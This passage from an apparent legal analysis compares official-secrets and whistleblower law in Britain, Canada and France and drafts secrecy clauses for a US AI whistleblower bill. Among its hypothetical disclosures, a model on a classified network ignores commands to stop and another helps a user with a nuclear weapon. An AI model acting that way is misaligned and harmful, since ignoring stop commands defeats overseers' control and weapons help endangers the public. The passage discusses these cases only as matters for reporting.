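| Intelligence officer, or someone the government has formally notified | Nothing, if the information relates to security or intelligence |
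| Other official or government contractor | That disclosing security, intelligence or defence information was damaging |
| Someone who received such information from an official in confidence | That the disclosure was damaging, and that she knew or had reasonable cause to believe it would be |

An engineer at an AI company who hears about a GCHQ finding during voluntary testing would probably be in the last group. Under section 7(3) of the Act, she may lawfully disclose the information, without her company's permission, to a Crown servant, such as a civil servant or a minister, "for the purposes of his functions". An engineer who works on a government contract has less freedom and may disclose the information only with official authorisation or as part of her contract work.

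The Act also has a defence for honest mistakes. A person is not guilty if she proves that she believed she had lawful authority and had no reasonable cause to think otherwise. This defence would help an engineer who shared a finding with a colleague after an official wrongly told her that the colleague was allowed to see it.

#### David Shayler and the official channels

Parliament deliberately left a public-interest defence out of the 1989 Act. In 1985 Clive Ponting, a defence official, was tried under the old law for sending a Member of Parliament documents about the sinking of the Argentine warship *General Belgrano* in the Falklands War. He argued that telling Parliament was in the interest of the state, and the jury acquitted him even though the judge had effectively told it to reject that argument. When the government replaced the law four years later, it refused to let defendants make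 the same argument.

In 1997 David Shayler, a former MI5 officer, gave documents to the *Mail on Sunday*, which published articles based on what he disclosed. He said he wanted to expose illegality and incompetence. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled before his trial that the Official Secrets Act 1989 gave him no public-interest defence and that this did not violate his freedom of expression.

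The Lords relied heavily on the existence of official channels. Lord Bingham pointed out that the ban was not absolute. Shayler could have taken his concerns to a staff counsellor outside the service, complained to ministers, or reported illegality to the Attorney General, the Director of Public Prosecutions or the police. If none of them acted, he could have asked for permission to speak more widely, and asked a court to review a refusal. A jury later convicted him, and he received a six-month prison sentence.

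This reasoning depends on the channels working. Shayler had not tried them, so the Lords did not have to decide what would happen to someone who had tried them and been ignored. A court review may also take months, and the judge may be reluctant to overrule the government's view of what would be damaging.

Britain has since added a channel with something close to a deeming clause. Under section 237 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a disclosure to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees official surveillance, does not breach a duty of confidence or "any other restriction" if it is made for the purposes of the Commissioner's functions. An engineer could use the section to report that an agency was using her company's model for illegal surveillance, but not to report that a company had released a model recklessly.

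#### What happened to the Law Commission's proposals

The Law Commission, an independent body that advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, reviewed official secrecy in 2020. Its report, *Protection of Official Data*, proposed an independent statutory commissioner with the power to investigate. People could have reported wrongdoing to the commissioner when telling anyone else would be an offence under the 1989 Act.

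It also proposed a public-interest defence for anyone, including journalists, charged with an unauthorised disclosure under the Act. Defendants would have to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was in the public interest for the recipient to know the information and that the manner of the disclosure was in the public interest. Under the second condition, a jury could still convict someone who published a method of attack when a warning would have been enough.

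Other proposals would have made the Act harsher. Prosecutors would no longer have had to prove that a leak by an official or contractor was damaging, only that the person was at fault in a defined way, and maximum sentences would have risen. The package as a whole would have made convictions easier, but in exchange it would have given people with good reasons for disclosure somewhere to take their concerns and a defence in court.

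In 2021 the Home Office said that the existing law was compatible with freedom of expression and that the Law Commission's proposals on whistleblowers could undermine efforts to prevent damaging leaks. The National Security Act 2023 replaced the older espionage laws, as the Commission had wanted, but it kept the 1989 Act's disclosure offences and created neither the proposed commissioner nor the proposed defence.

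### Canada's public-interest defence

In 2001, Canada enacted a very narrow version of the defence that British and American reformers want. It is in section 15 of the statute that Parliament renamed the Foreign Interference and Security of Information Act in 2024.

The defence in section 15 applies to only two offences, and only people "permanently bound to secrecy" can commit them. These are current and former staff of listed security bodies, and others the government has individually designated. Section 14 punishes them with up to 14 years in prison for revealing "special operational information", such as the identity of a secret source, the methods of covert intelligence collection or the weaknesses of the encryption that protects them. Section 13 punishes similar statements even if they are false. The defence does not apply to the older section 4 offence of leaking official information,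 or to passing secrets to a foreign power.

The defendant must prove that she acted to reveal a crime under federal law. She must reasonably believe that someone has committed or is about to commit the crime while carrying out duties for the Canadian government. Revealing incompetence, waste or a lawful but dangerous decision does not meet this test.

She must also have reported her concern internally before the disclosure:

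1. She takes it, with all the relevant information she has, to the deputy head of her organisation, usually its most senior official. If that is not reasonably practical, she goes to the Deputy Attorney General.
2. If she gets no response within a reasonable time, she takes it to the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, an independent watchdog.
3. She can rely on the defence only if the watchdog also fails to respond within a reasonable time.

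Read literally, the law would deny the whistleblower the defence if the watchdog gave any reply, even an unhelpful one. She may skip these steps only if the disclosure was necessary to avoid death or grievous bodily harm.

The court then decides whether the public interest in disclosure outweighed the public interest in secrecy. It must consider:

- whether she revealed more than was reasonably necessary;
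- how serious the alleged crime was;
- whether she tried other reasonable options and followed the relevant rules;
- whether she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was in the public interest;
- what public interest she meant to serve;
- how much harm or risk the disclosure created;
- whether there was an emergency.

These factors are sensible, and a drafter could borrow most of them. The problem is that a person must meet other conditions first, so a court may never consider the factors even if the person satisfies all of them.

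Nobody is known to have used the defence successfully, but there have been few prosecutions in which it could arise. The most prominent defendant was Cameron Ortis, a senior intelligence official in the national police, whom a jury convicted in 2023 of revealing special operational information to people under investigation. He was sentenced to 14 years. He argued that he had authority for what he did, rather than that the public needed to know. The defence may have discouraged some prosecutions, but a lawyer advising an engineer would have no known case of its success to cite.

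### The same engineer in Paris, London and Toronto

Suppose the engineer works in each of these cities in turn, and her managers are ignoring a finding that the country's intelligence agency gave her in confidence. As before, she also has unclassified evidence from the company's own tests.

| What she does | Paris | London | Toronto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports her own observations to a suitable authority | Job protected | Job probably protected | Job protected only in limited cases |
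| Gives the classified finding to a reporter: her job | Not protected | Not protected if the disclosure is an offence | Not protected |
| Gives the classified finding to a reporter: her trial | Whistleblower immunity does not apply | No public-interest defence | Public-interest defence does not apply |
| Gives the finding to an official entitled to receive it | No crime, but job protection doubtful | No crime, and job may be protected | No crime, but little job protection |

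In Paris, she would not have to show that the release would break the AI Act, because France's whistleblower law also covers threats to the public interest. But the law excludes defence secrets as a category of information (last row), so her company could argue that it may dismiss her even for telling a cleared official.

In London, the result depends on who produced the finding. If it came from GCHQ, giving it to a reporter is probably an offence under the 1989 Act. If it came from the AI Security Institute, a civilian body that tests models for the British government, and had no connection with intelligence or defence work, the disclosure might not be a crime under that Act. In that case, section 43B(3) would not apply, even if the finding were marked "secret", unless she had broken another criminal law. She would still have to show that going to the press was reasonable. Taking the GCHQ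 finding to a GCHQ official instead would not be an offence. GCHQ is not a listed regulator, but the Employment Rights Act could still protect her if she had already raised the problem with her managers and it was reasonable to go to GCHQ next.

The law may help her least in Toronto, even though Canada is the country with a public-interest defence. Unless the government had designated her as permanently bound to secrecy, she could not commit the offences to which the defence applies. Prosecutors might use section 4 instead, although an Ontario judge struck down parts of it as too vague and too broad in a 2006 case about a newspaper reporter. If the government had designated her, the defence would still fail, because her managers work for a company and ignoring a danger may not be a crime. She would have a better argument if she learned that government officials had criminally falsified the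 test.

Canada has no general federal whistleblower law for private employees. The Criminal Code makes it an offence to punish an employee for telling law enforcement about the employer's crimes, but this does not protect an employee who reports an AI release that is dangerous but legal. A separate law protects federal public servants, but it excludes the intelligence agencies and the armed forces.

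If the UK Parliament adopted the Law Commission's defence, a whistleblower who met its conditions would not be guilty of an offence, so section 43B(3) would no longer remove her employment protection. She could rely on the same facts to defend herself at a criminal trial and to claim compensation for her dismissal. But an employment tribunal might have to decide whether the public interest justified revealing a secret, possibly before any criminal court had considered the question.

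## The clauses compared on four disclosures about AI

Congress could copy a secrecy clause from any of these laws into an AI whistleblower bill. This comparison uses a hypothetical law that has no rule about secrets yet. It forbids employers to punish workers for reporting a security lapse, a legal violation or a serious danger connected with AI. A worker needs only a reasonable belief that the problem exists. She may report it inside the company, to an inspector general, or to the officials and Members of Congress listed in the U.S. Senate bill, S. 1792, but not to the press.

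### Six model clauses

A drafter might add one of these clauses to that law. They are simplified illustrations, not text from any statute or bill.

1. *Lawful act only*, from Sarbanes-Oxley and S. 1792: "An employer may not punish an individual because of any lawful act in making a report under this Act."
2. *Content exclusion*, as in France's rule on defence secrets: "A report is not protected if it contains classified information."
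3. *Exclusion except to listed recipients*, adapted from the civil service law: "A report that contains classified information is not protected unless the individual makes it to an inspector general, or to a member or cleared employee of a congressional intelligence or armed services committee."
4. *Savings clause*, adapted from the contractor and trade secret laws: "Nothing in this Act authorises a disclosure of classified information, or a disclosure that federal criminal law prohibits."
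5. *Cleared channel with a deeming clause*, adapted from the UFO law: "Inspectors general shall maintain a secure channel with cleared staff. A report made through the channel, and in compliance with its published instructions, is protected and does not violate any law, order or agreement that restricts the disclosure of information."
6. *Public-interest defence*, adapted from Canadian law and the Law Commission's proposal: "A person is not guilty of unlawfully disclosing information if she reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to expose a serious danger to the public, she had no effective official channel, she disclosed no more than she needed to, and the public interest in the disclosure outweighed the harm."

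Only the deeming clause and the public-interest defence can protect a person from prosecution. Neither removes anyone's job protection, so a drafter would probably combine them with one of the other clauses.

### Four disclosures

The test cases are:

1. An engineer tells a regulator that her company keeps its model weights on a poorly secured server. Nothing she reveals is classified.
2. An evaluator tells a Member of Congress, and an aide who has no clearance, the classified result of a government benchmark.
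3. A contractor tells the Pentagon's inspector general that a model on a classified network ignored commands to stop.
4. A researcher tells a journalist that a model helped a user with a nuclear weapon. The model's answer may contain Restricted Data.

| | 1. Weights, to a regulator | 2. Benchmark, to a Member and an aide | 3. Stop commands, to the inspector general | 4. Nuclear help, to a journalist |
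|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a crime today? | No | Probably, for the aide | No, if a cleared investigator receives it securely | Perhaps, if she passes on details |
| Lawful act only | Job protected | Probably not protected | Job protected | Job not protected |
| Content exclusion | Job protected | Not protected | Not protected if any of it is classified | Job not protected |
| Exclusion except to listed recipients | Job protected | Protected only for telling the Member, and only if the Member is on a listed committee | Job protected | Job not protected |
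| Savings clause | Job protected | Job arguably protected | Job protected | Job not protected |
| Deeming clause | Job protected | Job arguably protected, but she can be prosecuted | Job protected, and no crime if she follows the instructions | Job not protected, and she can be prosecuted |
| Public-interest defence | Job protected | Job arguably protected, but the defence is weak | Job protected, and she needs no defence | Job not protected, but the defence might succeed |

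### The poorly secured weights

All six clauses protect the engineer's job, as they should, because her report contains no government secrets. The lawful-act clause is slightly riskier for her than the others. If she confirmed the weakness by logging in to a server without permission, her company could argue that the login and the report were a single unlawful act.

Her report probably reveals trade secrets, since it describes how the company stores its most valuable property. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold 2025) warns that too broad a law might let disgruntled employees steal technical secrets and give them to competitors. Bullock and Arnold think S. 1792 avoids this by protecting reports of danger only when they are made to appropriate officials or within the company. That limit addresses the problem better than a secrecy clause would, because a regulator would not use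 the secrets to build a rival model.

She might prefer to report to a state regulator. Gitau and colleagues want S. 1792 to cover violations of state AI laws and to add state regulators and attorneys general to the list of recipients. This would be harmless in her case. But few state officials are allowed to receive classified information, so as the list grows, so does the need for a separate, shorter list of recipients for classified information.

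### The classified benchmark

The second case could easily happen. The June 2026 executive order directed the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA to develop the classified benchmarks, as Lau and colleagues describe. A new Congress takes over in January 2027, and the National Law Review article predicts that committees will ask contractors' staff for tips and advertise ways of sending them. An evaluator who typed a classified score into an ordinary web form would disclose it to whoever runs the website.

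Under the lawful-act clause, the evaluator would have to defend both of her disclosures. Congress and the executive branch have never settled whether a disclosure like hers to the Member is lawful. A judge could avoid that question by finding that her disclosure to the aide was unlawful and that this alone defeated her claim.

The content exclusion is simpler and harsher. It would deny her protection even if the Member chaired the intelligence committee and they had met alone in a secure room. The clause with listed recipients would protect what she said in that meeting, but not what she told the aide.

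That clause was written to treat results the same whichever agency classified them. Under the civil service law, protection for reports to Congress depends on the classifying agency, so copying its rule would protect an evaluator who reported CISA's score but not one who reported the NSA's. If the two agencies had produced the score together, the evaluator might not know which rule applied.

The public-interest defence would probably fail at her trial because she had official channels and the aide did not need the exact score to understand that the model was dangerous. She should have gone to an inspector general first and asked how to reach the committee securely. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes section 306 as requiring inspectors general to give such guidance within seven days, but the bill's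 text puts that duty on the Director of National Intelligence. The report's version is better for whistleblowers, since a complaint may be about the Director.

None of this helps an evaluator whom the law does not cover. If she works for an independent testing organisation, the AI company may be able to get her removed from the project even though it does not employ her. Gitau and colleagues would therefore extend the ban on retaliation to any organisation that can influence her work under a written contract. They would also let her go straight to court if the Labor Department's procedure did not suit her case.

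### The model that ignored stop commands

The contractor in the third case took her concern to an office with cleared investigators and told nobody else, as security officials would want. The content exclusion would still let her company fire her if her report contained anything classified. An employee who saw that happen might reasonably conclude that an anonymous leak was safer than an official report.

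She may not be able to avoid classified details either. The bare fact that the model kept running might be unclassified, but the logs that prove it are probably classified, and she can't move them to an ordinary computer to find out whether they are.

The lawful-act clause should protect her, but she might have to prove that the investigator had the right clearance and a need to know, which is information the government has and she doesn't. Under the deeming clause, she would have to show only that she followed the published instructions. If the inspector general's office sent an investigator who lacked either, she would not be criminally liable for the office's mistake.

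The weakness of the deeming clause is the word "compliance", which comes from the UFO law. A prosecutor might argue that the contractor lost her immunity because she absent-mindedly carried her phone into the secure room. A drafter could add:

> A breach of the channel's instructions removes protection only if the individual knew of the breach and it exposed classified information to a person not entitled to receive it.

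*New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, a law firm's summary, describes the Pentagon reporting programme in the House's draft defence bill. The programme would be open to members of the armed forces, civilian staff, and contractors and subcontractors at any tier, and would include procedures for classified information. The draft emphasises reporting in "good faith". If that became a condition of protection, the company could argue that the contractor reported the model because she was angry about a lost bonus. The test of reasonable belief is safer for her because it depends on what she knew about the model, whatever her motive.

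### The nuclear answer

No clause protects the researcher's job, because journalists are not on the list of recipients. Her criminal risk depends on what she told the journalist. The journalist can write the story from a warning that the model gave a user serious help with a bomb design, without seeing the model's answer, which may be Restricted Data.

The public-interest defence would therefore matter mainly for disclosures between these two. If the journalist did not believe her and she named the component that the model had helped with, a jury might accept that she needed to. It would be much less likely to accept that she needed to hand over the working instructions.

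The case also shows why a clause on "classified information" should mention Restricted Data. The Classified Information Procedures Act, the 1980 law on handling secrets in criminal trials, includes it in its definition, and an AI law could do the same:

> "Classified information" means information that an executive order requires to be kept secret in the interest of national security, and Restricted Data.

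### Withholding permission or removing protection

The most important choice of wording is between "nothing in this Act authorises" a disclosure and "a report is not protected if" it contains certain information. The two lead to different results in an employment case, though both can be read as simply refusing to excuse leaks.

If the company fires the evaluator the morning after her meeting in Congress, a law with the savings clause requires her to prove that she reported to a listed recipient, that she reasonably believed there was a danger, and that the report contributed to her dismissal. The clause itself doesn't add to what she must prove. It prevents her from arguing in criminal court that Congress implicitly permitted the disclosure, so prosecutors can still charge her, but her claim against the company may survive.

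Under the content exclusion, her claim fails once it is clear that the report contained the classified score, whatever the company's real reason for firing her. She would lose even if her managers had written to each other that they did not care about the score and wanted to stop her from embarrassing them.

The savings clause can make a company compensate an employee who broke the law. The government can still punish her for revealing the secret, but if the company could punish her too, it would benefit from the mistake of someone who complained about it. The company can still dismiss a careless employee if it proves that it would have dismissed anyone who gave a classified result to an uncleared person. In practice, unlike the exclusion, the savings clause makes the company prove its reason for the dismissal.

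A court might nevertheless read a savings clause as removing protection, especially if the clause copied the contractor laws' phrase "rights to disclose". "Nothing in this Act authorises" is better for the employee, but a drafter who wants her claim to survive should write that down:

> Nothing in this Act authorises a disclosure that another federal law prohibits. This section does not by itself defeat a claim for retaliation.

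The words "this Act" also matter because they extend the savings clause beyond the whistleblower section. The U.S. House of Representatives draft would require licensed auditors to refer some imminent catastrophic risks to the US Attorney General within seven days, and to every state attorney general who has asked to take part. If an auditor's evidence were a classified benchmark, the auditor could refer the matter but could not lawfully include the result in a referral to officials without clearances. A savings clause limited to the whistleblower section would not make this clear.

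A deliberate leak is different from a careless one, and the savings clause alone seems too generous to a person who knowingly gives a secret to someone who may not have it. A narrow exclusion could deal with her:

> A report is not protected to the extent that the individual knowingly disclosed classified information to a person who she knew was not entitled to receive it.

The evaluator would lose protection for telling the aide if she knew he had no clearance, but would keep it for telling the Member as long as she believed the Member was entitled to know.

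Employees must be able to understand whichever wording Congress chooses. According to Sayidali and colleagues, a March 2026 Government Accountability Office report found that sweeping nondisclosure agreements discourage employees from reporting even when the agreements are unenforceable, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. A vague secrecy clause could also discourage reporting.

### Reports that mix secret and open facts

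Most real reports will be mixed. The evaluator might tell the Member five things that she saw in the company's own tests and one classified score. Under the model content exclusion, that score would strip protection from the whole report, because the clause applies to any report that "contains" classified information. This wording would fix the problem:

> An exclusion in this Act removes protection only from the information it applies to. A disclosure to each recipient is a separate disclosure.

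The company could still say that it fired her for disclosing the score and not for the other five points. That is a question of fact, which the evidence would often help to answer. The company's explanation would be believable if the security office reported the breach and the company had dismissed other people for similar ones, but not if the only complaint came from the manager of the delayed product.

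An employee who hid a secret inside a long unclassified report, as security officials might fear, could still be prosecuted for disclosing it, because only the rest of the report would be protected. Combinations of facts are a harder problem, since agencies can classify a combination even when each fact in it is unclassified. The wording should still work, because the "information to which it applies" would then be the combination. The company could not use the classified combination to justify punishing an employee for reporting one of the facts alone.

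### Honest mistakes

A worker may not know that information is classified, or may wrongly think that the recipient has a clearance. S. 1792 has no rule for such mistakes, but a drafter could add one:

> An exclusion in this Act applies only if the individual knew, or a reasonable person in her position would have known, that the information was classified and that the recipient was not entitled to receive it.

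A clause that required actual knowledge would be easier on employees, but it would reward those who avoid looking at the markings. The reasonable-person test would rarely excuse an employee who forwarded a page stamped "Secret". The test would help the researcher if she had given the model's nuclear answer to a regulator, because the answer had no marking and she may know little about weapon design, but it would be less likely to help a nuclear physicist in the same job.

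An engineer may also make the opposite mistake and believe that her evidence is classified when it is only confidential company data. The exclusion would not apply, since it covers only information that is in fact classified, but she would probably keep quiet and so never find this out. She could use the cleared channel to check quickly whether a document is classified.

This rule would not protect an employee who knows that a document is classified but thinks officials classified it only to avoid embarrassment. She may be right, but if each employee could act on her own view of what deserves to be secret, the exclusion would protect very little. She should therefore take the document to the cleared channel and complain about the classification there.

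### Information classified after the report

An agency can decide that information is secret after an employee has reported it. The TSA, for example, issued its formal order that the text message about cancelled flights contained sensitive security information in August 2006, four months after it had fired Robert MacLean. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 2008, reasoning that the agency was applying regulations that already existed when he spoke to the reporter.

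An AI company might try something similar. If the contractor reported an unmarked log, her managers could ask the Army to review it, and then cite the new classification as a reason to fire her. The law could prevent this:

> A court shall decide whether information was classified at the time of the report. Later classification does not remove protection from an earlier report, but it applies to any disclosure the individual makes after learning of the classification.

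The same date should apply even if the government later declassifies the information. Otherwise, an employee could leak a secret and hope that later declassification would protect her report. Dated records would make the rule easier to apply. The Senate Intelligence Committee explains that section 307 of its bill would require the Director of National Intelligence to notify Congress and the Archivist whenever the Director uses a special power to declassify properly classified information.

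This rule does nothing for the researcher, because Restricted Data is secret from its creation. Only the rule on honest mistakes could protect her.

### Who has to prove what

The burdens of proof in S. 1792 already favour the employee in a dispute over why the company punished her. She does not have to show that her managers meant to retaliate. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected that requirement under Sarbanes-Oxley, which uses the same rules on proof.

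These rules matter because companies usually have another explanation for dismissing an employee who raised concerns. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. When an employee handles secrets, her company can also cite how she handled them as the reason for dismissing her.

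Neither S. 1792 nor the model clauses specify who must prove that information was classified. The grammar of the clause may decide it. "Lawful act" is part of what the employee has to prove. "A report is not protected if" looks like an exception, and in *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), an age discrimination case, the Supreme Court applied the usual rule that a party relying on an exception must prove that it applies. An employee should not have to depend on that inference:

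> The employer has the burden of proving, by clear and convincing evidence, that an exclusion applies. At the court's request, the agency responsible for the information shall state within 30 days whether it was classified at the time of the report, at what level and by whom.

This would also spare the employee from having to testify about a possible crime to win her job back. The agency has to answer the court because the company might object that it can't prove what only the government knows. The agency would not need to reveal the contents, and could answer the judge privately if the classification was itself sensitive. The state secrets privilege could still keep other evidence out of the case.

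Thirty days is a long time for an employee to go without a salary. Gitau and colleagues propose allowing courts to order temporary relief once there is reasonable cause to believe the company retaliated. A court could then keep a cleared employee on the payroll without returning her to classified work.

### Accusations of theft or hacking

If a company cannot claim that an employee disclosed a government secret, it may accuse her of stealing a company secret. If the engineer attached a network diagram to her report on the model weights, the company could allege that she stole a trade secret or entered a restricted folder. Under the lawful-act clause, she would then have to disprove a crime before anyone looked at the server. Under the savings clause, the allegation alone would not defeat her claim.

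The company also controls much of the evidence. It decides which folders are restricted, so it could lock one on the day she complains and then claim it had always been restricted. She should be able to disprove that with access logs, but she would need a lawyer and a court order to get them.

A law could treat obtaining the information and reporting it as separate acts:

> A claim under this Act does not fail because the individual broke a law or policy in obtaining information. The employer may rely on the breach only if it proves that it would have taken the same action against an employee who had made no report.

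The company could dismiss the engineer for using a colleague's password if it showed that it dismisses everyone who does so. It could not fire her for a minor breach that it normally ignores and that it found by searching her laptop for the first time after her report.

Sometimes a company discovers an employee's breach only after firing her. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), a newspaper publisher learned during an age discrimination lawsuit that the employee it had dismissed had copied confidential financial documents. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the copying did not defeat her claim but did limit what she could recover. Normally, the publisher would not have to rehire her and would owe back pay only up to the day it discovered the copying. An AI law could likewise limit a whistleblower's remedies for such a breach without barring her claim.

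The company might also sue the engineer for taking the diagram. The existing trade secret immunity would not help if the weak security broke no law, so the new law should extend it:

> An individual is not liable under any trade secret law for disclosing information in confidence to a recipient listed in this Act, if she reasonably believed that the information was relevant to a report under this Act.

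This would not protect a person who sent the diagram to a competitor, which is the danger that Bullock and Arnold describe.

Instead of firing or suing her, the company could cancel her shares for alleged misconduct. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether the current bills would prevent this, and propose adding one sentence that expressly lists it as a form of retaliation. For a researcher whose shares are worth more than several years' salary, this protection could matter more than the right to get her job back.
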